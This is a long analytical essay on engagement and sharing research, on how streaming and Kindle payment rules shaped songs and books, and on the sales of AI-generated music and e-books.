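Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, expected arousing articles to spread further because sharing is itself an action. They collected 6,956 articles from the *New York Times* home page in autumn 2008, 20% of which made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Software counted the positive and negative words in every article, and human raters scored 2,566 of them for particular emotions, usefulness, interest and surprise. The researchers then estimated how an article's chance of making the list changed if it scored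 one standard deviation above average on one of these measures, which is higher than about five articles in six. They allowed for the article's length, its author's fame and how long it was displayed prominently on the home page.

| Feature of the article | Change in its chance of making the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical value | +30% |
| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
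| Surprise | +14% |
| Positive tone | +13% |
| Sadness | −16% |

These are relative changes, so an unusually infuriating article had about a 27% chance of making the list instead of 20%. Usefulness and interest, which many people would count as merits, mattered about as much as anger. But the reasons depended on how people shared. Useful articles were slightly less likely to be among those bloggers wrote about most, perhaps because a blogger has little to add to a recipe.

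Berger and Milkman followed this with three experiments in which people read one of two versions of a story and said how likely they would be to share it, from 1 to 7. In the first, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. The average answer was 5.7 if the airline refused to pay and 3.4 if it was willing to help. In the second, 49 people read about a sausage company's new spokesman, and were more willing to share the story if he was a rabbi than if he was a farmer (4.0 compared with 2.9). In the third, 47 people read about a woman who had to relearn her grip after an injury. They were less willing to share the story if she had been hurt in the September 11 attacks than if she had fallen down the stairs at work (2.4 compared with 3.8). In each experiment, the group that was more willing to share the story also reported feeling more energetic.

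The experiments didn't test awe or anxiety, and nobody actually shared anything. The versions also differed in more than emotion. An airline's refusal to pay gives people a practical reason to warn their friends, and some participants may have thought it tasteless to pass on a story about a victim of the attacks.

Whether positive posts spread further than negative ones seems to depend on the subject. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that tweets about COVID-19 research were retweeted 7.5% more for each extra positive word, while negative words made no clear difference. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports that tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, were retweeted more when their language was negative, but not when it was positive.

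### Moral language and a test with letters

In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues studied words that combine moral judgment with feeling, such as "shame". Tweets about contentious topics got about 20% more retweets for each of these moral-emotional words they contained, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. The usual explanation is that moral language signals which group a person belongs to, and emotional language gives others a motive to share the message.

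Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned the method by using it to test a deliberately absurd theory, that messages with more of the letters X, Y and Z spread further. They found this correlation in four of their six datasets. People don't share messages because of these letters, so this kind of analysis can find patterns that don't explain why people share. Moral language may still make people share more, but a correlation in a large collection of tweets is weak evidence that it does.

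### Headlines shown to random visitors

A publisher can get better evidence by showing different versions of an item to randomly chosen people. Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait, did this thousands of times between 2013 and 2015. One of its founders' first successes was a video originally captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". It drew 17 million views after they renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", according to *When curiosity gaps backfire*.

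*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of Upworthy's tests, each comparing about four headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, only 1.39% of views led to a click, so one negative word would add about one click per 3,100 views.

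Whole headlines differed much more. One story had a click rate of 1.10% with its best headline and 0.66% with its worst. Since the story was the same, its quality can't explain the difference.

The estimates for single words are less secure, because Upworthy assigned headlines at random but editors chose the words in them. An editor who added a negative word may also have made the headline more mysterious. The word counts were also crude, since they included "kind" in "kind of important" as a positive word.

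Clicking and sharing also seem to respond to different emotions. Upworthy's visitors clicked more on headlines with sad words and less on those with moral, fearful or joyful words, while the result for anger was unclear. *New York Times* readers were less likely to email sad articles and more likely to email angry or worrying ones. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this is because clicking is private, whereas people share partly to influence what others think of them. Another likely reason is that Upworthy's visitors had seen only the headline, while people who email an article have often read it. A model rewarded for clicks could therefore learn to favor sadness, while one rewarded for shares could learn to avoid it.

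### Longer sessions and unhappier users

None of these studies measured whether people were glad they had clicked. Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, shows why they might not have been. After a certain number of items, any more waste the reflective self's time, but the user can't leave until one fails to tempt the impulsive self.

Kleinberg and colleagues derive formulas for the average session length and the average benefit to the reflective self:

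Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

*v* is the average value of an item that the reflective self still wants, and *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. *p* is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness", as in potato chips. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the part the user would rather have skipped.

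The table shows four feeds with *v* at 1.5 and W at 1.

| Feed | Items the user wants | Unwanted extra items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| More moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Even more moreish (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | −4 |

The second and third feeds both produce sessions of 14 items, so a platform that looks only at session length can't tell them apart, although one is worth seven times as much to the user. In the fourth case, the reflective self expects visits to leave the user worse off, so the user quits the platform. If the platform changes only moreishness, engagement peaks at 15 items, where the benefit reaches zero, so a user may be most active just before quitting.

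In the model, moreish content isn't always bad, because the more tempting items may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together before they diverge. Return visits are more informative than long sessions because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, and users of the second and third feeds would both return.

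### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers have to ask people to find out whether they value what a platform selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, ranked by predicted engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. The latest tweets provide a baseline, since people may choose to follow angry accounts, and many earlier studies of emotion on Twitter didn't control for that.

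The tweets Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets only very slightly more (by 0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement did not match what users said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

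Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference alone could therefore make feeds more pleasant but show people less from those who disagree with them.

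This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

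### Experiments with live feeds

Milli's participants judged tweets in a survey, but later experiments changed the feeds that people used every day. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one that Brady led with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky during the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned people a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a feed of the latest posts, or a feed that demoted toxic posts and people who posted constantly. Compared with the feed of the latest posts, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people whose feed demoted toxic posts and constant posters enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

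Brady argues that platforms can reduce toxic content without worsening users' experience. However, the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the experiment doesn't show what a platform would give up if its algorithm did raise engagement. X's algorithm apparently does raise engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users to the algorithm or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction.

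How researchers ask people what they want also affects whether people prefer the resulting feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their preferences to a baseline feed 48% of the time, and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. When they stated their preferences through a structured manual method instead, the resulting feed and the baseline were close to even, at 33% to 28%. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement rather than replacing it.

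### From posts to stories and songs

All of these studies used news, marketing stories or social media posts. Someone scrolling through a feed decides quickly about each item, whereas someone who chooses a novel may spend ten hours with it. The emotions that attract people to creative work may also be different. Sadness made people less likely to email a news article, but many readers choose a tragic novel partly because it is sad. Negative words brought Upworthy more clicks, while Interiano and colleagues found that happier songs were more likely to reach the British charts.

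Suspense is harder to interpret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a cliffhanger raises *p* because it tempts people to start the next chapter, but it may also raise *v* because people enjoy suspense. Evidence from feeds can't show which effect is larger. None of the studies above measured whether people regret finishing a thriller, or whether viewers who watch a whole series in one night value it less than those who watch an episode a week.

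Music has a similar problem, since autoplay can add streams that the listener never chose. Searching for the same song a month later is a deliberate choice, so a platform could learn more from that search than from another hour of background listening.

A fiction platform could test suspense by randomly assigning readers to one of two versions of a serial, one with cliffhangers and one whose chapters end at a natural pause. It could record how many readers finished and how many chose the author's next book, and ask everyone who started, including those who gave up, whether the story was worth their time. If the cliffhangers kept more people reading but left them less satisfied and less likely to return, completion rates would overstate how much readers valued suspenseful stories. If readers of the cliffhanger version were also more satisfied, suspense would be part of what made the story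 good, at least by the readers' own standards.

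## How payment rules changed songs and books

Platforms also use audience data to decide how much to pay creators. When a platform changes what it pays for, songwriters and authors have an incentive to raise a different measure, and researchers can compare works from before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment. The comparison is most convincing if the rule changed on a known date and did not apply to some similar works. Amazon's switch to paying authors per page read in July 2015 at least has a known date. Streaming replaced record sales over many years, so its effects on songs are harder to separate from those of other changes in pop music.

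### How streams become royalties

Spotify pays rights holders in proportion to their share of streams rather than a fixed amount per stream. According to its guide for artists, roughly two-thirds of its music revenue goes to rights holders. If an artist has 1% of a country's streams in a month, the artist's label or distributor receives 1% of the recording royalties there.

*How Many Music Streams Does It Take to Earn a Dollar?* (Meyn et al., 2023) uses two subscribers to illustrate the "pro rata" system, which pools subscribers' fees and divides them by each artist's share of all streams. Amber pays €5 a month and plays Artist 1 90 times, while Sasha pays €10 and plays Artist 2 ten times. The service keeps 30%, which leaves €10.50. Artist 1, with 90% of the streams, gets €9.45 and Artist 2 gets €1.05, so most of Sasha's money goes to someone he has never played. Under a "user-centric" system,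 which divides each subscriber's fee separately, Artist 1 would get €3.50 and Artist 2 would get €7.

The pro rata system gives heavy listeners more influence over who earns. Using a survey of 3,326 Germans, Meyn and colleagues estimated that a user-centric system would move almost €170 million a year on Spotify, mainly from hip-hop and electronic dance music to genres such as rock, metal and classical. The figure is rough because they applied German listening habits to Spotify's whole market.

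Under both systems, a play counts as a stream once it lasts 30 seconds, and a two-minute song earns as much as an eight-minute one. *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms* (2024) gives the example of a user who listens to one artist for 12 minutes. Four three-minute songs fill that time and produce a third more streams than three four-minute songs.

The gain from shorter songs depends on fans listening for a fixed amount of time. A fan who plays her three favourite songs once each produces three streams, however long the songs are. The royalty pool also doesn't grow with the number of streams, so if every artist's streams rose by the same proportion, nobody would earn more.

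### Noise tracks and the 1,000-stream rule

The clearest response to the 30-second threshold came from people who upload white noise and rain sounds. Listeners play these recordings in the background for hours and may not notice where one track ends. Fortune (2023) reported Spotify's complaint that some uploaders cut their tracks short to collect more royalties, and that two minutes of noise could count as four streams. Since April 2024, noise tracks have had to last at least two minutes to earn royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Changes to Spotify's royalty model, including the 1,000 annual streams royalty policy*. The account of uploaders' motives is Spotify's, but there is no obvious artistic reason to split rain sounds into 30-second tracks.

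In April 2024, Spotify also stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* says these tracks had been earning an average of three cents a month and made up 0.5% of all streams. Their royalties, about $40 million a year, now go to tracks above the threshold. A track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify does not disclose.

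Under Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold, a track's 1,000th stream is now worth far more to the artist than its 999th. Spotify argues that the rule discourages people from uploading thousands of tracks and faking a few streams of each. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) models a different kind of fraud, in which a dishonest artist whose track would otherwise fall below the threshold may buy more fake streams to reach it. In the model, this leaves all artists worse off. Both arguments could be right, because the rule could discourage the first kind of fraud while encouraging the second.

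### Whether streaming shortened songs

In January 2019, the average song on the American Hot 100 chart lasted about three and a half minutes, 20 seconds less than five years earlier. Morris (2019), in *Songs Are Getting Shorter. Blame the Economics of Streaming Music*, attributed the change to payment per play. The Independent's *The future of songwriting* speculated that songwriters could earn up to six times as much by cutting every song to about 32 seconds, but hit songs have remained far longer than that.

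Some producers say that streaming makes them keep songs short. Bart Schoudel, who worked on Charli XCX's album *Brat*, said that shorter songs get more streams (Eliezer, 2026, *Why shorter songs are dominating the industry*). Mark Ronson complained that songs had to last less than three minutes and 15 seconds because Spotify downgrades those that people don't finish (Newser). His concern was promotion rather than the royalty for each play. But Jaime Gough, an Australian music publisher, said he hadn't noticed songs getting shorter because of streaming (The Music Network, *Is streaming making songs shorter in Aus, or just the USA?*).

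The decline in song length began before streaming. Spotify only reached the United States in 2011, and The Economist's *Stay tuned* found that American number ones averaged four minutes and 22 seconds in 1990 and three minutes and 34 seconds in 2024. Chien (2025), in *Why Songs Seem Shorter*, notes that songs averaged about two and a half minutes in the early to mid twentieth century, partly because a side of a 78 rpm record could hold only three to five minutes of good-quality sound. CDs later removed most of the limit, and the average passed four minutes in the 1990s.

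Meyn and colleagues found that songs became about 2.5 seconds shorter each year over a decade. They describe this as a 10% fall in five years, but songs started at about 239 seconds, so the five-year fall is closer to 5%. They also say the trend doesn't prove that streaming made songs shorter.

Since 2019, songs have become longer on some charts and shorter on others. MusicRadar's *I don't know if we're going to get back to Bohemian Rhapsody-length* summarises a BBC analysis which found that the average song in the UK Top 40 lengthened from about three minutes and 15 seconds in 2019 to just under three and a half minutes in 2025. The Music's *Are Hit Songs Getting Longer In 2025?* reports that American top ten hits lengthened by more than 20 seconds in 2024, and that more songs took over a minute to reach the chorus. Yet Chien reports that songs on Spotify's charts averaged about three minutes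 in 2024, 30 seconds less than in 2019. The 30-second threshold alone can't explain why hits got shorter and then, on some charts, longer again.

Genre also affects song length. Hip-hop songs in the American top ten lengthened by 38 seconds between 2015 and 2017, then shortened by 12 seconds in 2018 and by 51 seconds in early 2019, according to Billboard figures quoted by The Music Network. Averages for so few songs vary a lot, but such sudden changes look more like fashion than a response to a payment rule that had been in place for years. Hip-hop's growing popularity also lowers the average length of all hits, because its songs tend to be short. That can't explain the whole decline, since Chien found that the average length fell by at least 17 seconds in each of the five leading genres between 2018 and 2024.

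Short videos give musicians another reason to write short songs. Andrew Mall, who studies music and media, told The Washington Times (2025) that young artists post hooks on TikTok and producers turn the popular ones into whole songs. A song that grew out of a ten-second clip may be short regardless of Spotify's payment rules. TikTok and streaming both grew in the late 2010s, so chart averages can't separate their effects.

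The 30-second threshold also gives musicians a reason to start singing early, before listeners skip the track. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin studied the ten biggest American hits of each year from 1986 to 2015 in *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (2018). The average time before the singing began fell from about 23 seconds in 1986 to about five seconds in 2015 (SBS's *How music streaming is changing the sound and style of pop songs*). But Spotify was available to Americans for only the last few of those years. *Catering to the impatient digital listener* (2024) extended the study to 2020 and found that songs mostly continued to speed up and get to the point sooner, but it found only weak evidence that Spotify added to the trend.

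Léveillé Gauvin also compared 60 popular songs from 2015 with 60 less popular ones by the same artists. Contrary to his prediction, features meant to grab attention, such as an early vocal, didn't distinguish the popular songs from the others. Musicians may therefore be following a convention that does little to make any particular song popular. The Weeknd's "Blinding Lights", which Chien describes as Spotify's most-streamed song, has an introduction of almost 30 seconds.

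A shorter song isn't necessarily worse. Kendrick Lamar's tracks averaged five minutes and 37 seconds on his 2012 album *good kid, m.A.A.d city* but three minutes and 57 seconds on *DAMN.*, which won a Pulitzer Prize (Slashdot's *The Economics of Streaming is Making Songs Shorter*). *The Rise of Streaming Music and Implications for Music Production* (Hiller and Walter, 2017) presents a model in which streaming could, under some conditions, lead musicians to release fewer but better songs. Meyn and colleagues suggest that listeners may like shortened songs less, but they didn't test this. Chart data can't show whether shortening a song makes it worse. A fair test would play people a long and a short version of the same song and ask which they preferred.

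### From borrowed books to pages read

Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, which began in July 2014, lets subscribers borrow e-books, many of them self-published. At first, Amazon paid an author the same amount for every borrowed book once the subscriber had read 10% of it, as Duntemann (2015) explains in *Paying by the Page Turn*. A 20-page story qualified after two pages, while a 150,000-word novel qualified after 15,000 words. According to *Amazon Changes Kindle Unlimited Payout Method*, a post on an author's blog, the flat payment had encouraged many more short works and given authors of longer ones little reason to join.

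On 1 July 2015, Amazon began paying authors for each page that a subscriber read for the first time. It said authors had asked for payments that better reflected the length of their books and how much of them customers read (BroadwayWorld published the announcement). The July rate was 0.578 cents a page, according to Dodecahedron Books' *Thoughts on Kindle Unlimited, V2* (2015). *228 KENPs is average read per borrow on Kindle Unlimited* puts the last flat payment at $1.35 and Amazon's standard page at about 185 words. The table combines these figures for books read to the end.

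| Length in Amazon's pages | Approximate words | Payment in June 2015 | Payment in July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,700 | $1.35 | $0.12 |
| 100 | 18,500 | $1.35 | $0.58 |
| 234 | 43,000 | $1.35 | $1.35 |
| 600 | 111,000 | $1.35 | $3.47 |
| 1,000 | 185,000 | $1.35 | $5.78 |

Payment for the 20-page story fell by more than 90%, while payment for the 600-page novel more than doubled. The new rule also made it more important to keep people reading. If a subscriber gave up on the long novel after 100 pages, its author now earned 58 cents instead of the full $1.35. Authors earned nothing from rereading, whereas a musician gets another stream every time a fan replays a song for at least 30 seconds.

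Advisers told authors to adapt at once. The Write Life's *Into Kindle Publishing?* (2015) recommended longer books. The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties* suggested bundling novellas into collections of at least 200 pages. Authors are paid per page read, so bundling helps only if subscribers go on to read novellas they wouldn't have borrowed separately.

This advice shows why authors might have written longer books, but not how many did. The average length of books in Kindle Unlimited could have risen just because novelists joined and writers of very short works left. Cader (2015), in *Trick Rather Than Treat?*, reports that Amazon introduced different rates for different countries that autumn, which makes a simple comparison of 2014 with 2016 less reliable. A better study would follow the same authors before and after July 2015 and compare them with similar authors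 who never joined.

Authors also disagreed about what the new rule would reward. Before the change took effect, Fortune (2015) reported that some feared it would favour cliffhangers over more complex books. According to Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015), the thriller writer J. A. Konrath earned more from his novel *Whiskey Sour* under the new system and believed this was because people liked the book and so finished it. His explanation is plausible for a book with more than 1,400 reviews, but the number of pages read doesn't by itself show whether readers loved a novel or only wanted to find out who committed the crime.

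### Padded books and Amazon's response

Some publishers raised page counts by filling the back of a book with older stories or other extra material, a practice authors called book stuffing. A link near the front sent readers straight to the end, and authors complained in 2016 that Amazon's system counted the skipped pages as read.

In early 2016, Amazon capped payment at 3,000 pages per reader for each title. At the July 2015 rate, 3,000 pages still earned about $17, almost 13 times the old flat payment. In 2018, Amazon told authors to keep bonus material below about 10% of a book. Both rules limited what a publisher could gain from padding, but neither rewarded authors for pleasing their readers.

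If a book is stuffed with old stories and subscribers follow a link past 2,000 pages of them, the skipped pages are counted as read. Adding a subplot to a novel is different, because subscribers who read it really have read more, and it may be the best part of the book. Better page counting can exclude skipped pages, but it doesn't measure whether a subplot is good.

### Web novels sold by the word

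By then, Chinese websites had been selling fiction by length for over a decade. In 2003, the literature site Qidian began charging members two cents per 1,000 words (The China Project, 2022) and paid authors a share of their readers' payments. Between 2002 and 2010, online novels grew from thousands of Chinese characters to millions.

*The Story Behind China's Online Literature Boom* (Global Voices, 2017) argues that paying writers by the word harms quality because they churn out text to earn more. Payment by the word does reward length, but online publishing also removed the cost of printing and let authors add chapters for years. Novels might therefore have become longer even if readers had paid a fixed price for each book.

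Padding is also risky when readers can stop after any chapter. Suppose a serial has *N* equally long chapters and a reader who finishes one goes on to the next with probability *c*. The average number of chapters read is then

(1 − c^N) / (1 − c)

With 100 chapters and *c* at 99%, the average reader gets through about 63 chapters, and 37% of readers reach the end. If the author stretches the same plot over 200 chapters and *c* stays at 99%, the average rises to 87. If the slower pace reduces *c* to 98%, the average falls to 49, and the author earns less than with the 100-chapter version.

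The author breaks even if 98.5% of readers continue from each chapter to the next. Readers then still pay for about 63 chapters on average, but only 5% reach the end, and those who read 63 chapters have seen half as much of the plot as before. Payment by length therefore discourages only padding that drives readers away quickly, and a writer could make a story considerably slower and less satisfying without losing income.

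Payment by the chapter gives authors a reason to slow the plot and end each chapter with an unanswered question. Frequent updates also leave little time for revision. According to *China's novel approach spreads its web* (Zheng, 2026), Alborov, a writer for the website WebNovel, has written about 3,000 words a day for four years, which is more than four million words. He also spends two to three hours a day reading comments and talking to fans, so payments aren't the only way he learns what readers want. Newer Chinese platforms are free to read and earn money from advertising, so they have a reason to value reading time even if readers wouldn't pay for the next chapter.

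South China Morning Post's *China's online publishing industry* reports that academics have criticised Chinese web novels for stock characters, incoherent plots and a lack of literary merit. Payment by length might explain rambling plots, but it doesn't explain stock characters well, because they take no more words to describe than original ones. Readers may enjoy stock characters, or writers may rely on them to meet daily deadlines. Wang and Wang, who studied Qidian, argue that researchers have concentrated on how the platforms exploit writers and given too little attention to the creativity the platforms have encouraged.

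## How AI-generated music and books have sold

Payment by length favours writers who can produce text quickly, and since late 2022 language models have let anyone do that. Music generators such as Suno and Udio have done the same for songs. People have uploaded enormous numbers of these works to shops and streaming services. Most find few buyers or listeners, though a handful have become hits. It is much harder to tell how far the hits and the failures reflect the quality of the works.

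### AI tracks on Deezer

The most detailed figures for music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that uses its own software to detect tracks generated entirely by AI. Deezer (2025) reported that these tracks rose from about 10% of new uploads in January 2025 to 28% that September. By January 2026 they made up 39%, or about 60,000 tracks a day, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). The share reached 44% in April, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In June the service received nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

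AI-generated tracks get 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams. The company judged up to 85% of those streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. If 85% is right, real listeners to AI tracks account for only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and says this is why they get so few streams. The low number of streams therefore doesn't show that people heard the tracks and rejected them. Comparing uploads with streams also exaggerates the failure of AI music, because the uploads are all new while the streams include decades of older songs. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if people see AI fraud as a serious problem.

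The music libraries that new subscribers bring from other services show what people collect without Deezer's restrictions. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. If the two groups are similar, at least 31% of users have AI music without realising it. But a library of thousands of tracks counts even if only one is AI-generated, so the 57% shows how widely AI music has spread but very little about how much people like it.

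### The Velvet Sundown, Xania Monet and Breaking Rust

The Velvet Sundown, a rock band with no human members, appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and passed a million monthly listeners in July. Its profile later described it as a synthetic music project with human creative direction. Spotify's monthly figure counts everyone who has played an artist at least once in the previous 28 days, so someone who plays one song out of curiosity about AI music adds as much to it as a fan who plays the whole album every day. The band had about half a million listeners when journalists began to ask whether it was real, and many of those who came later may have come because of the news.

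Xania Monet is a virtual R&B singer created by Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi who writes the lyrics and generates the music with Suno. In autumn 2025, her song "How Was I Supposed to Know?" topped Billboard's R&B digital sales chart, which counts paid downloads. It then entered a Billboard radio chart, which depends on what station managers choose to play. They may have liked the song or thought an AI singer would get people talking. Monet's success also doesn't show how Suno's music would have done without Jones's lyrics.

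"Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, whose vocals, instruments and image came from AI, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in mid-November 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. That chart ranks country songs by weekly paid downloads and excludes streams, although most people now stream music. Press reports put the song's winning total at about 3,000 downloads. Buying that many at $1.29 each would cost less than $4,000, so a promoter could afford to buy first place. There is no evidence that anyone did so for Breaking Rust, but even 3,000 sincere purchases would be weak evidence of what millions of country fans prefer.

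### Whether listeners can tell, and whether they mind

In November 2025, Deezer (2025) published a widely quoted finding that 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. About 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one human song, and had to decide which were fully AI-generated, as Ross (2025) explains in *97% of people “can’t tell the difference” between AI and human-made music*. If one mistake counted as failure, 87.5% of people would have failed by tossing a coin for each song. The participants did even worse, perhaps because one of the AI songs sounded particularly human. The test was therefore hard to pass, and the result doesn't show whether people enjoy AI music.

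People also report less interest in AI music than before. In Wendel's 2026 figures, 61% of streaming users would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier, and 41% would like to filter such songs out. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest fell between May and November, mainly because people who had been positive became negative. About a third were indifferent.

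These are stated preferences, and someone who wants to filter out AI music may still enjoy an AI song if nobody tells them it is AI. To measure the stigma, researchers would have to play the same song to two random groups, label it as AI for only one, and compare how often each group returns to it. Deezer's streaming figures can't isolate the label's effect, because the company also stops recommending the tracks it labels, and either could explain the low number of streams.

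Readers may also penalise books they suspect of being AI-generated. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines such suspicions in Amazon reviews of technical and trade non-fiction. If suspicion lowers ratings, a dull book written entirely by a person could be rated lower too, while a well-edited AI-generated book could avoid the penalty.

### New books on Amazon

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that the number of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to over 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI detector. It detected almost no AI text in books released before 2023, but the share of new books in which it detected some rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

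The two economists define quality as whatever makes people buy a book and measure it mainly by the number of customer ratings, which closely follows sales. This measure can't show whether AI books are badly written. The title of a later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, replaces "quality" with the more accurate "usage".

AI books are much less popular on average. They had an average of 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for other books, although many of the AI books were newer and had had less time to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that an AI book gets about 61% fewer ratings in its first six years. Readers gave AI books an average of 4.22 stars and other books 4.46.

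Most of this gap comes from who uses AI. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had few readers, were more likely to adopt it. When the economists compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, possibly because the models improved or because better authors started using them.

The average new book can become less popular while the number of popular books rises. Suppose 10% of 1,000 new books find a real audience one year, and 5% of 3,000 do a few years later. Each new book is half as likely to succeed, but there are 150 successes instead of 100. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern on Amazon. As the number of releases grew, moderately successful books, such as the 500th most popular new book in a category each month, became more popular, but there was no detectable change among the top 200.

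To estimate the benefit to readers, the economists calculated consumer surplus, which is what books are worth to their buyers beyond the price. In the simplest version of their model, it is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ_j e^(δ_j))

where δ_j is the appeal of book *j*. The logarithm means that each addition to the total counts for less than the one before. If the sum is 4 for human-written books and AI books add 1, the surplus rises from ln 5 to ln 6, or by 11%, although the sum has risen by 25%.

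With a more elaborate version of this formula, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus by less than 1% in 2023, over 3% in 2024 and about 7% in 2025. In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, they suggested an eventual gain of a quarter to a half, but a later version, summarised in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), put it at about 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak rate.

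Even the smaller estimates may be too high. The model estimates a book's appeal from its number of ratings, so a one-star rating from a buyer who feels cheated counts as much as a five-star one. This could matter for travel guides, where monthly releases grew about ninefold and buyers may discover mistakes only on holiday. The formula also leaves out the time people spend sorting through bad books.

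### Sales of AI-assisted fiction

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers had daily sales figures and could analyse whole books instead of previews. They used Pangram to estimate how much of each book was AI text.

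| AI text in the book | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None detected | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Books in the last row sold about half as many copies each as books with no detected AI text. This gap is smaller than the one in Reimers and Waldfogel's ratings, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that hardly sold. But by the second quarter of 2026, books with more than 25% AI text accounted for about 20% of sales in the sample. The most successful of these sold 80,431 copies in a year and earned $643,000 before Amazon took its share.

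A hit like that shows that a novel containing AI text can sell well, but not that a model can write a bestseller unaided. In a book with 30% AI text, a person may have devised the plot and written the best scenes. Sales figures also don't separate copies sold through readers' recommendations from copies sold through the author's advertising.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books have diluted the market. They report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. This comparison exaggerates the dilution, because the sample began with books released in January 2023 and every later quarter added new titles to older ones that still sold a few copies. A fairer comparison uses each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception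 was the group containing fantasy and horror, where such books earned 35% more and AI had spread least. A boom in fantasy could also explain this exception, so it is weak evidence that AI caused the losses elsewhere.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before language models arrived have published more since 2023. Authors can publish more even while each book earns less. The Week's *When bots write books* describes Jess Michaels, who has published 117 historical romances and is considering giving up because her sales have dropped so far. If imitators have taken some of her readers, her falling sales don't show whether her writing has got worse.

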